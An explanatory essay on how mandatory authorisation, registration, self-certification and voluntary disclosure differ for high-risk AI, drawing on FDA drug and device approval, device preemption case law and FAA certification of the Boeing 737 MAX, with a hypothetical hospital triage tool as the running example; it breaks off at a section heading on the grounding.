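# Mandatory authorisation and voluntary disclosure for high-risk AI: what binds a developer and who pays for harm

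## What makes a governance decision binding

In most countries a company may not sell a new medicine, put a new type of airliner into service or run a nuclear reactor until a public authority approves it. Such a law, called an authorisation regime, makes an activity unlawful until a named authority, or a body it recognises, permits it. Most AI systems reach their users without such permission. The main exceptions are in medicine, where the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved 950 AI-enabled devices by August 2024 (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*). Most of what the public knows about the safety of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, comes from documents that the developers write about their own work.

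A regulator's approval can determine what a developer may lawfully do, whereas a developer's own document does not, even if both describe what the product is for and how it performed in tests. For example, a developer has the same legal freedom to act after publishing a model card (a short document on a model's purpose, test results and limits) as it had before. But if the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withholds its certificate from a new aircraft design, an airline that flies passengers in the aircraft anyway breaks the law, however safe the aircraft is. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, writes that model cards produce no binding decisions "with legal or financial force", and *Policy Cards* (2025) likewise classes them as descriptive, in contrast to rules that allow or deny an action. Saparning is right about legal force but overstates the point about financial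 force, because a court hearing an injury claim may treat a developer's own warnings as evidence of what the developer knew.

### From permission to publication

Several instruments fall between a licence and a voluntary report. The table ranks them by how much say a public body has over whether the activity may start.

| Instrument | What the firm does first | Who judges safety beforehand | What breaks the law |
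|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Applies and waits for a yes | A public authority or a body it recognises | Starting without the yes, or outside its terms |
| Registration | Files information with an authority | Usually nobody | Failing to file; under some laws, starting unregistered |
| Self-certification | Checks its own product against legal requirements and declares that it meets them | The firm | Selling without the declaration, or with a false one |
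| Mandatory disclosure | Publishes or reports what the law lists | The firm, if anyone | Silence or false statements; the release itself stays lawful |
| Voluntary disclosure | Publishes what it likes | The firm, if anyone | Nothing, unless the statement deceives |

The name a statute gives a rule does not reliably show what kind of rule it is. Guha and colleagues separate licensing, in which officials review and deliberate before they grant anything, from registration, which is closer to a formality that tells the government who is doing what. They point out that some "registration" is actually licensing. A US pesticide maker "registers" its product, but the Environmental Protection Agency weighs the costs and benefits of the pesticide's use before it accepts the registration. Even a maker that has filed all its papers cannot legally sell the product until the agency accepts the registration.

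The EU AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets mandatory requirements for a class of high-risk systems. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the Act only encourages firms to follow the same requirements for minimal-risk systems. Before sale, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which shows that it meets the legal requirements. If the maker may carry out the assessment alone, the procedure is self-certification. If the law requires a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated for the job, the maker needs that body's approval and the procedure is an authorisation. The ranking of registration above self-certification is also debatable. Registration gives the state a larger role, but self-certification usually comes with substantive standards, so it may require far more of the product.

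Recent American legislation on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, has mostly made disclosure mandatory, as California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act does. The federal instrument, a June 2026 executive order, is weaker still. It set up a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with government evaluators and expressly ruled out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance (Koonin, 2026, *Regulating AI Development*).

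A firm that discloses voluntarily is free to disclose less later, or to stop. NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, found that developers' documents varied widely in breadth and depth. Meta gave a percentage breakdown of training data sources for its first LLaMA model but only a general description for Llama 2. Smakman and Davies (2024), in *New rules?*, used case studies of how Britain regulates medicines, finance and carbon emissions, and concluded that industry-led schemes are no substitute for regulators with real enforcement powers. They grant that none of these sectors closely matches AI, but there is a strong case for applying their conclusion to any commitment that a company can drop without penalty.

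### The triage tool

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a general-purpose model and sells access to it. A vendor builds a triage tool on the model to help hospitals decide which arriving patients need attention first. A hospital buys and uses the tool. It fails to flag one patient, who suffers a loss of $10 million.

The developer, the vendor, the hospital and the patient are all involved, but these facts don't settle who bears the loss. That may depend on whether the developer published a model card that warned against medical use or one that advertised medical test scores, whether the vendor needed a regulator's clearance and obtained it, and whether hospital staff had a chance to catch the mistake. Contracts between the three firms may also shift the cost from one to another, but the patient has not signed any of them.

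### Five questions

Five questions bring out what a governance decision about the tool, or about any other AI system, actually does:

1. Is the activity unlawful without a yes?
2. Who decides, on whose evidence?
3. Can the yes be conditioned or withdrawn?
4. What sanction follows a breach, and who may seek it?
5. Who pays for harm, and does the permission change that?

Whether a rule is mandatory and whether it requires prior permission are separate questions, and real regimes combine the answers in nearly every way. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, binds every company that processes personal data within its scope, but *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) notes that a company needs no prior administrative authorisation even for high-risk processing. Describing AI in hospitals as "regulated" therefore gives little indication of whether the vendor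 had to wait for approval.

Even where permission is required, the applicant may supply the evidence. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, defines approval regulation as a scheme where a firm cannot legally market a product until a regulator approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. In the aviation model that the proposal follows, the manufacturer and the FAA design the tests together. In drug regulation, the company sponsors the trials and the agency's experts review the results. The quality of a regulator's decision therefore depends on how far it can check the evidence it receives.

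An approval that nobody can revisit becomes less binding as the product changes. Guha and colleagues ask when an update is substantial enough that a developer must apply again, and they report no settled answer. The question is harder for the triage tool, because the developer may update the underlying model while the vendor leaves its own software unchanged. An approval granted in January may therefore no longer describe the tool in use in June. The usual remedies are conditions, expiry dates and powers of suspension, but a regime can have a strict entry test and still lack all of them.

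Another problem with sanctions is who may seek them. A statute may set a large fine but let only a state attorney general pursue it. The fine then goes to the state, while an injured patient gets nothing and may be unable to sue under that statute.

Finally, permission to do something does not settle who pays for the harm it causes. A licensed driver who runs somebody over still owes damages. Liability can also exist where no permission is required. *Certified Safe* observed in 2024 that any firm in the United States could legally train a model of any size, and added in a footnote that such firms still faced some liability for negligence.

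### Legal force and financial force

A decision has legal force when a person who ignores it risks a prohibition, a penalty or a court order. It has financial force when ignoring it costs money in another way, through damages, loss of insurance, or loss of market access because customers will not buy. Each can exist without the other. If the hospital's insurer refused to cover any triage software that lacked an independent audit, the hospital might be unable to use such software, even though no law forbade it. A penalty can also be lawful but too small to matter. Malgieri and Pasquale argue that AI companies treat small fines as a cost of doing business.

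Damages are the part of financial force that depends most on legal doctrine, and four concepts do most of the work.

Negligence is liability for carelessness. The patient would have to prove that a defendant owed them a duty of care, fell short of it, and so caused the loss. The patient could sue the developer, the vendor or the hospital for negligence, or all of them, but would need different proof against each.

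The standard of care is the level of caution a court expects of a reasonable person or firm in the defendant's position. For the hospital, that means testing the tool and supervising its use as a competent hospital would have done. Statutes, industry custom and a firm's own written policies can serve as evidence of the standard, which is one way a voluntary document comes to have financial consequences its writer did not intend.

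Under strict product liability, the patient must show that the tool was defective, for example in its design or warnings, and that the defect caused the harm, but need not show that anybody was careless. Legal systems differ on whether software, or a model that customers use over the internet, counts as a product.

Preemption is the American rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law. Because most injury claims in the United States arise under state law, a federal approval can, in some circumstances, bar a claim that a patient would otherwise have had. The approval then changes who pays for the harm, because the loss stays with the patient.

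### Unlawful until justified, or lawful until harmful

The dispute over whether high-risk AI should need permission is about who carries the burden of proof. Malgieri and Pasquale, two law professors, would put it on the company. Under their proposal, the law would presume a high-risk system unlawful until its provider showed that it met requirements for security, non-discrimination, accuracy, appropriateness and correctability. They take their definition of high risk from the draft EU AI Act, which covered AI in medical devices and cars as well as fields such as hiring and policing. They take the burden of proof from the GDPR, which already requires companies to demonstrate that their data processing complies. They considered the draft Act's conformity assessment a "timid" version of the same idea because it covered a fixed list of uses and gave the public no right to see the justification.

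They argue that AI systems are opaque and change quickly, that regulators are short of money and staff, and that the developer knows more about a system than anyone who might investigate it. They add that litigation may take years to produce a useful precedent, and that some injuries are too serious for money to repair.

Malgieri and Pasquale also describe a dilemma for regulators who act late. In 2023 the Italian data protection authority barred ChatGPT and Replika, a companion chatbot, after many people had come to rely on them. They think that the authority was right, but that by then both withdrawing the systems and leaving them in use would hurt people. Their evidence of users' distress is press coverage, so the scale of the harm is uncertain. The same reasoning applies to a hospital that has reorganised its emergency department around a triage tool.

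A licence can also allow good uses of a technique while blocking bad ones. Researchers found that people who searched on Bing for information about Parkinson's disease tended to show distinctive tremors in their mouse movements, which only machine learning could detect. Malgieri and Pasquale would license health care providers to draw that inference for early diagnosis and refuse anyone who meant to use it to discriminate. Damages are poorly suited to this, because people turned away on the basis of a hidden inference may never learn of it.

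Malgieri and Pasquale concede that their "unlawful until justified" standard may not look workable now, and suggest starting with the largest companies' most troubling practices, perhaps with systems that affect more than a million people. They want audits, renewals and lawsuits to continue after a licence is granted, since a company may promise to meet a standard and later abandon it. Licence fees would help fund the regulator.

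The opposing case is that AI should be lawful without prior approval and that the law should step in only when it does harm. A court hearing a claim after an injury knows what went wrong, while a regulator has to guess in advance. Requiring permission delays every system, including the harmless ones, whereas damages apply only to systems that hurt somebody. The prospect of paying damages also gives a firm a reason to take care without an official specifying how. *Rules for Robots*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, lists the licensing of advanced AI among proposals that risk "Ready! Fire! Aim!" rulemaking, in which policymakers adopt a solution before anyone understands the problem.

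Critics of licensing also object that a general-purpose model, unlike a car, has no single task against which to set a standard. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, add that a licensing agency would take months or years to establish, and that licences could entrench the richest companies, several of which have asked for them. These difficulties are serious, but they do not justify waiting until someone is injured. Guha and colleagues themselves recommend adverse-event reporting and third-party audits under government oversight.

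Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution, argues that requiring safety tests before a frontier model is released is unlikely to work, because the risks are too broad, the uses too flexible and the technology too fast-moving, and because no country can constrain what the others build. But Koonin does not contest rules on the use of AI within a country, and names medical diagnosis among the uses where regulation is feasible. On that view, a government in the triage case could sensibly require permission for the vendor's tool but not for the developer's model.

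Drug law shows the danger of acting only after harm. In 1937 an American company tested a new liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and shipped it across the country. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people, as *Certified Safe* recounts. The next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. One disaster does not prove that every risky product needs a licence. But the triage tool's failures would be harder to spot than a poisoning, which is a reason not to wait for harm. To be compensated, the patient would have to discover that the software had missed something, prove that a flag would have changed the outcome, and find a defendant able to pay $10 million. If vendors can expect most patients to fail at one of those steps, the threat of damages gives them little reason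 to take care.

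## Reading a drug or medical device approval

FDA permission makes it lawful to sell a drug or medical device, but its effect on liability depends on the type of permission. A patient injured by an approved brand-name drug can usually still sue the maker. A patient injured by a device often cannot sue if the device passed the FDA's strictest review, but usually can if it passed a lighter one. The hospital's triage tool would probably go through a lighter review, if it needs permission at all.

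### How a new drug gets approved

American drug law bans anyone from putting a new drug into interstate commerce unless the drug has an approved application (21 U.S.C. 355, *New drugs*).

A company needs an exemption from the ban before it can test a new drug on people. To get one, it sends the FDA an investigational new drug application, which contains laboratory and animal results, details of manufacture and a plan for the trial. The trial may begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. The FDA can impose a "clinical hold" to stop a trial before or after it has begun. An ethics committee must also approve the trial, and participants must normally give informed consent.

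Trials usually run in three phases. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to perhaps 20 to 100 people to look for side effects and find a safe dose. In phase 2, they give it to up to several hundred patients to see whether it appears to work. Phase 3 may involve thousands of patients and usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. By the end, the company must have evidence of safety and "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from adequate and well-controlled investigations.

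The FDA can check a company's evidence for itself. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, notes that the agency agrees the testing protocol with the developer and has statutory powers to obtain trial results and patient data. It can also inspect a drug company's processes and systems at will. The institute still lists overreliance on industry among the limits of the FDA model, because companies may hold most of the expertise in new fields.

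After the trials, the company files a new drug application and pays a fee. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page lists a fee of $4,600,753 for an application that needs clinical data and half that for one that does not. Makers of approved drugs also pay an annual fee of $416,857 per product. A small business can ask for a waiver on its first application. The application fee pays for a review and does not guarantee approval, but a company whose application fails can resubmit it without paying again.

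The FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review. If the drug has a new active ingredient, the agency then aims to reach a decision within ten months, or six if it has given the drug priority. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 estimates the median time from receipt to approval at 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones. According to preliminary figures, 68% of standard applications and 76% of priority applications from fiscal 2024 succeeded in the first round. An unsuccessful applicant gets a letter listing the deficiencies and may try again. The company has to wait for the FDA's decision even if the agency misses its deadline.

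An approval covers a particular product, made in a particular way, for the uses on its FDA-approved label. Doctors may prescribe the drug for other uses, but the company generally may not promote those uses. Significant changes need a further application, called a supplement. For fiscal 2024, the FDA counted 1,411 supplements for manufacturing changes that needed its approval in advance and 1,796 for changes that did not. Drug law therefore has workable rules for when a change needs new approval, but those rules depend on the product changing slowly and in ways the maker controls.

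The company's duties continue after sales begin. It must report serious side effects, and the FDA can require further studies, restrict distribution or order new warnings. The agency can also withdraw an approval after offering the company a hearing, and it does not have to wait for an injury. In *USV Pharmaceutical Corp. v. Weinberger* (1973), the FDA had withdrawn its approvals of products containing citrus bioflavonoid because the maker submitted no adequate and well-controlled studies showing that the products worked. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the maker's claim that an exemption for older drugs protected them.

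### The routes for devices

The FDA sorts medical devices, from tongue depressors to pacemakers, into three classes by risk. Most devices in the lowest class need no review before sale. Devices in the highest class generally need premarket approval, in which the FDA decides whether there is reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The company normally submits clinical data, and the FDA may inspect the factory and consult an outside panel.

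Most other devices that need review go through 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the statute. The company compares its device with a "predicate", a device already lawfully on the market. The FDA clears the new device if it is "substantially equivalent", meaning it has the same intended use and is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. Technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. The statute calls the filing a "notification" but, as with the "registration" of pesticides, the law requires more than the name suggests, because the company cannot sell the device until the FDA agrees.

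A third route, De Novo classification, is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate. The FDA examines their safety and effectiveness directly, and each device can then serve as a predicate for later ones.

The table below gives the 2027 fees from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* page and counts of the devices that took each route. The 2025 totals come from Emergo by UL, a consultancy. The AI totals come from IntuitionLabs, a software vendor that tabulated the FDA's list as it stood on September 5, 2026. The FDA says this list is not comprehensive.

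| Route | Standard fee | Small-business fee | All devices authorised in 2025 | AI-enabled devices on the FDA list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval | $636,732 | $159,183 | 41 | 21 (1.3%) |
| De Novo | $191,020 | $47,755 | 27 | 40 (2.5%) |
| 510(k) | $28,653 | $7,163 | 3,238 | 1,553 (96.2%) |

The lighter route is also faster. For devices submitted in fiscal 2024, the FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) gives an average of 144 days to a 510(k) decision. The FDA had the file for 75 of those days, and the company spent the other 69 answering questions. Premarket applications that did not go to an outside panel took 320 days on average. The 23 premarket approvals of early 2026 took longer, averaging nearly 599 days in an analysis by the investment bank BTIG, although a few outliers raised that average (MedTech Dive, 2026).

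Of the 3,462 fiscal 2024 510(k) submissions that the FDA accepted for review, it cleared 2,886, or 83%. The FDA found substantial equivalence in 95% of its decisions on that year's submissions, but this figure makes clearance look more automatic than it is because it leaves out applications that companies withdrew or abandoned.

A more serious criticism of the 510(k) route is that a predicate may have reached the market by comparison with an older device. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) argues that gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of such comparisons. For example, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the predicates of one metal-on-metal hip implant, the DePuy ASR XL, back through more than five decades of earlier devices. The FDA had cleared the ASR XL without a new clinical trial. The maker recalled its ASR hips in 2010 after many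 patients needed repeat surgery.

### What each permission does to an injury claim

The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 forbid states from imposing device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" federal ones. A damages award can count as such a requirement, because the court is in effect finding that the maker should have designed or labelled the device differently. Whether a patient can sue therefore depends on whether the FDA's permission created a federal requirement that the state's rule could conflict with.

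Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery after her pacemaker failed. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let the claims over the device's design, manufacture and warnings go ahead. The pacemaker had come through the 510(k) route, which compares a device with an older one and does not require any particular design, so there was no federal design rule for a jury to contradict. The Court also noted that the average 510(k) review took about 20 hours, compared with 1,200 for a premarket approval.

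*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) had the opposite outcome. A balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart treatment after his doctor inflated it beyond its rated pressure. This catheter had premarket approval, and the Court held, eight to one, that the approval did impose federal requirements because the maker had to produce the device almost exactly as the FDA had approved it. The Riegels' claims that the design and label should have been different therefore failed.

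Under *Riegel*, a patient can still sue under a state rule that matches a federal one, for example by showing that the maker departed from the approved manufacturing process. But the patient has to identify the federal requirement and prove that the maker violated it, often from documents that the maker holds. The Court had already held in *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001) that patients cannot sue under state law on the ground that a company deceived the FDA.

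The rule for drugs is different. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a clinician injected Diana Levine with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug by a risky method. The drug entered an artery, and she lost her forearm to gangrene. The FDA had approved the label, which warned of the danger but did not rule out the method. The Court still upheld her award against Wyeth by six votes to three. Congress has not written a preemption clause for prescription drugs like the one for devices, and FDA rules allowed Wyeth to strengthen its warning without waiting for permission. There was also no clear evidence that the FDA would have refused the change.

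Makers of generic drugs, by contrast, must copy the brand-name label, so in *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011) the Court barred claims that they should have given stronger warnings. Two patients with the same injury from the same drug may therefore have different rights, depending on whether the pharmacy supplied the brand-name or generic version.

Among devices, a stricter review can leave an injured patient with less recourse. The drug cases show that strictness alone does not cause this, since new drugs face at least as demanding a review as high-risk devices. Recourse depends on whether Congress has displaced state law and whether the maker was free to do what the patient says it should have done.

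The majority in *Riegel* defended the result by arguing that a jury sees only the patient a device has hurt, while the FDA also weighs the patients it has helped. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, replied that Congress had passed the 1976 law after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, injured many women, and was unlikely to have meant to take away patients' remedies. The majority's argument is persuasive for a risk that the FDA examined, but much weaker for one that came to light only after approval, when the patient may be the first person with a reason to investigate.

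### AI-enabled devices

The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices has grown from 950 in August 2024 to more than 1,600. The great majority have 510(k) clearance, although people often describe them all as "FDA-approved". An even larger share of all devices authorised in 2025 took the same route, so it is not a special loophole for AI developers. The 2026 article on patient outcomes covered 1,357 devices, 78% of them in radiology, and found only three that researchers had tested for their effect on patients' health. Such tests matter because a device may detect an abnormality accurately without changing what happens to the patient.

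Recalls give some indication of how well clearance screens out faulty devices. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) examined the public records of 903 devices and found that companies had recalled 43 of them, or 4.8%, a median of 1.2 years after authorisation. Most of the recalled devices had come through 510(k), but so had most of the others, so this is weak evidence on whether the route is to blame. But only 13 of the 43 recalled devices had a reported clinical performance study, compared with about half of all the devices, so recalls were roughly twice as common among devices without a reported study.

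Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, examined whether recalls were associated with a lack of clinical validation and with the maker being publicly traded. They found 182 recall events affecting 60 of 950 devices, with about 43% of the recalls in the first year after clearance. Publicly traded companies made around half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recall events. This may be because investors press these companies to launch early, or because hospitals use these companies' devices more.

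Neither study shows that missing trials caused the recalls. Recalls also vary in seriousness, and a company that monitors its product closely may recall it more readily. Still, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) sensibly concludes that if devices from less rigorous routes prove more prone to problems, hospitals should introduce them in a controlled way, with closer monitoring, until there is good evidence. A hospital can do this whatever the FDA has decided.

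A change to cleared software ordinarily needs a new 510(k) if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the statute has also allowed a company to submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, how it will test each one and how it will deal with the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without further authorisation, but the ordinary rule still applies to any change outside the plan. The FDA issued guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. According to IntuitionLabs, 10.2% of new AI clearances had one by 2025.

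Some clinical software needs no review because a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes it from the definition of a device. To qualify, a program must meet four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace. It must work with medical information of the kind found in a patient's record. It must support a health professional's decision about care, and the professional must be able to check the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on these conditions. It had expected exempt software to offer a range of options. It now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

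The triage tool would have difficulty meeting the last condition. A nurse in a crowded emergency department may have only seconds to consider a flag, and the vendor may be unable to explain how a general-purpose model produced it. A patient the tool fails to flag is an even harder case, because the nurse has no recommendation to check. If the tool also reads heart traces or scans, it does not qualify for the exemption.

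If the tool is a device, the vendor would look for a predicate. The FDA has already cleared triage software, including, in 2026, an Aidoc product that uses a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. But a predicate must have the same intended use, so software that prioritises scans for a radiologist might not qualify as one for a tool that ranks patients at the door. If the vendor found a suitable predicate, it would pay $28,653, or $7,163 as a small business, and could expect to wait about five months. Otherwise it would probably need De Novo classification.

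The vendor would also have to manage changes to the underlying model. If the developer replaced the model, the vendor would need to show that the change fell within an authorised plan, or work out whether the change needed a new clearance. A contract that let the vendor keep using the old version would make this much easier.

Under *Lohr*, a 510(k) clearance would not prevent the patient from suing the vendor over the missed flag, and it might not help the vendor much at trial. In 2016 a federal appeals court let a judge keep the 510(k) history of a pelvic mesh implant from the jury, reasoning that it had little bearing on safety. If the device had premarket approval instead, most claims about the vendor's design and warnings would fail, and the patient would have to seek the $10 million mainly from the hospital. The Supreme Court has not decided how these rules apply to De Novo devices.

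### The cost of delay and of wrongful approval

The FDA can harm patients by approving a bad product or by delaying a good one. Bad approvals are easier to notice, because researchers can count the injured. Patients who die while a drug is under review seldom know it would have saved them.

The best-known estimate of the harm from delay comes from Philipson and colleagues (2008), who studied the faster reviews that followed the introduction of user fees in 1992. They put the benefit of earlier access at the equivalent of up to 310,000 years of life, and the loss from drugs later withdrawn for safety at no more than about 56,000. They converted estimated gains to buyers and sellers into years of life, so these figures are not counts of patients saved. Because the fees paid for more reviewers, the result is better evidence for funding a regulator properly than for lowering its standards.

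The right standard also depends on the disease. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated that for pancreatic cancer, regulators should accept around ten times the conventional 2.5% risk of approving an ineffective drug. Patients with few other options lose little by trying a drug that fails. The same reasoning would support a stricter test for a product whose users already have a good alternative.

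Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. About a third later had a significant safety event, usually a new boxed warning or a safety announcement. The FDA or the maker withdrew only three products. A new warning does not prove that the original approval was wrong, because the benefits may still outweigh the risk. But safety events were more common among products approved close to the FDA's deadline, which suggests that time pressure can reduce the quality of review.

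A single error can also harm many people. The painkiller Vioxx was sold in the United States from 1999 to 2004, and Graham and colleagues (2005) estimated that it caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease there.

There is less evidence on devices. The BTIG analyst quoted in MedTech Dive stresses that slow decisions strain small companies, which may run short of money while they wait. That cost is real, but it doesn't show how much the delay harms patients. For the triage tool, the harm from a five-month wait depends on how many urgent cases the tool would catch that nurses now miss, which a vendor cannot know without a clinical study.

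### The five questions answered

The federal government enforces all three permissions. It can seize products, ask a court for an injunction or prosecute. A deliberate attempt to defraud or mislead can lead to prison. An injured patient cannot sue to enforce the federal statute and has to rely on state law, which is why preemption matters so much.

The permissions also differ in how easily the FDA can withdraw them. Statute sets out procedures for withdrawing a drug approval or a premarket approval, but the rules for withdrawing a clearance are less clear. In *Ivy Sports Medicine v. Burwell* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the FDA could not undo a knee implant's clearance merely by declaring it a mistake, and had to use the formal process for reclassifying devices.

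| Question | New drug approval | Premarket approval of a device | 510(k) clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the activity unlawful without a yes? | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the type of device is exempt |
| Who decides, on whose evidence? | The FDA, on the company's trials | The FDA, on the company's safety and effectiveness data | The FDA, on the company's comparison with an older device |
| Can the yes be conditioned or withdrawn? | Yes, through the label, further studies and withdrawal after a hearing | Yes, through conditions of approval and withdrawal after a hearing | Yes, but rescinding a clearance is harder |
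| What sanction follows a breach, and who may seek it? | Seizure, injunction or prosecution, by the federal government | The same, plus civil fines | The same, plus civil fines |
| Who pays for harm, and does the permission change that? | A brand-name maker can still owe damages; generic makers often escape warning claims | The maker escapes most design and warning claims | The maker can still owe damages |

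## Reading an aircraft certificate or a reactor licence

An airliner's design, the factory that builds it and each finished aircraft all need permission from the FAA. The agency relies on the manufacturer's employees for much of the checking. Crash victims can still sue the manufacturer of an approved aircraft. Nuclear law combines a licence with a scheme for paying victims. Reactor owners must insure each site, all owners share the cost of a large accident, and the law limits the total they owe.

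### Three certificates for one aircraft

A manufacturer first needs a type certificate, which records the FAA's finding that the design meets federal standards for airworthiness, noise, fuel venting and exhaust emissions. The FAA's *How it Works* divides the process into seven phases, beginning with a briefing on the proposed aircraft. The manufacturer and the agency agree which standards apply and how the manufacturer will show that the design meets them, usually through a combination of analysis, ground tests and flight tests. Certifying a wholly new type commonly takes five to nine years.

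A manufacturer that changes an existing design can apply for an amended type certificate, and the FAA then concentrates on what has changed. Unaffected parts may stay under older rules. The Boeing 737 MAX reached the market this way in March 2017. It was the twelfth derivative of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Like the 510(k) route for medical devices, an amended certificate lets a company build on an old approval, but the company has to show directly that the changed parts meet the standards.

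The second permission is a production certificate, which allows the manufacturer to build copies of the approved design. The FAA audits the factory's quality system before granting the certificate. According to the FAA's *Production Certificates*, the holder can then obtain an airworthiness certificate for each aircraft "without further showing".

The airworthiness certificate covers one aircraft and attests that it matches the approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) with Boeing, before the company delivers a 737 MAX to an American customer, one of its employees certifies to the FAA that the aircraft is airworthy, relying on the factory's build records. If a danger emerges later, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which makes it unlawful to fly the affected model until the owner complies.

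A factory certificate would add little for the triage tool, because copies of software are identical. But each hospital would use the tool with different patients, staff and computer systems, and FDA clearance does not cover an individual installation the way an airworthiness certificate covers an individual aircraft.

### The manufacturer's staff as inspectors

The FAA's certification service has more than 1,300 engineers, inspectors, test pilots and other specialists to oversee nearly all American civil aircraft, engines and propellers. It cannot examine every part of a new airliner, and federal law lets it delegate checks to qualified private people. Under the Organization Designation Authorization programme, a large manufacturer sets up a unit of its own employees to act on the agency's behalf. A Boeing engineer in that unit, who is still paid by Boeing, may review a colleague's work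 and find, for the FAA, that it meets the standard.

The manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft better than anyone in government, and without them certification would need a far larger agency or take much longer. But under delegation the applicant supplies part of the judgement as well as the evidence. The FDA also depends on companies' data, but its own staff generally decide whether the data are good enough.

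The House Committee found several cases in which this arrangement failed on the MAX. In 2013 a Boeing employee with FAA authority agreed to a plan to describe new flight-control software as part of an existing function, which would avoid tougher certification requirements and more pilot training. In 2016 another such employee raised concerns inside Boeing about the same software, including what would happen if a sensor fed it bad data. The employee did not pass these concerns to the FAA, and Boeing did not adequately change the design.

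In a draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff, 43% of respondents said the agency delegated too much certification work to industry. But career officials also told the committee that FAA managers had overruled the agency's own experts at Boeing's request, a problem that taking work back from Boeing would not have solved.

### What the FAA knew about the flight-control software

The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and their size and position made the nose tend to rise in a sharp, high-speed turn. Boeing created MCAS to correct this because the aircraft had to handle such turns properly to be certified, even though airline passengers would hardly ever experience one.

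Two groups at the FAA needed to know about MCAS. One decided whether the aircraft met airworthiness standards. The other, the Aircraft Evaluation Group, decided how much extra training pilots of older 737s would need before flying the MAX. Boeing wanted no more than "Level B" training, which a pilot could complete in a few hours on a computer or tablet. "Level D" training would have required a full-flight simulator, which costs millions of dollars, and would have taken pilots away from paying flights. One Boeing employee worried in an email about being blamed for costing the company "tens of millions of dollars" if the FAA required more than Level B.

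In June 2015 Boeing employees told the Evaluation Group that MCAS could activate only in the high-speed turn, as Boeing had originally designed it. Boeing later extended its speed range from about Mach 0.6–0.8 to about Mach 0.2–0.8, which included the low speeds around take-off and landing. Boeing admitted in its agreement with the Justice Department that it had told the airworthiness group about this change but not the Evaluation Group. In August 2016 the Evaluation Group, still unaware of the change, provisionally chose Level B.

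One FAA office therefore knew about the expansion of MCAS, but another made the training decision without that information. The Transportation Department's inspector general similarly found that Boeing had failed to inform "key" FAA personnel before the agency set the training requirements and certified the aircraft, as Fortune (2025) reported. A regulator that divides a decision between offices needs a way to ensure they all judge the same product.

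Boeing was also free to keep some information from the FAA entirely. MCAS acted on a reading from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In a Boeing simulator, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation, compared with the four seconds assumed in federal guidance, and described the result as "catastrophic". The House Committee notes that no rule required Boeing to share this result. An applicant can therefore submit all the evidence a regulator asks for and still withhold a bad test result.

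On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit worked out which switches would disable the system, and the crew landed safely. The next day, a different crew took off in the same aircraft without knowing how the first crew had disabled MCAS. The system pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, another faulty sensor reading brought down Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, killing all 157 people on board and bringing the death toll from the two crashes to 346.

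### The grounding and the new law

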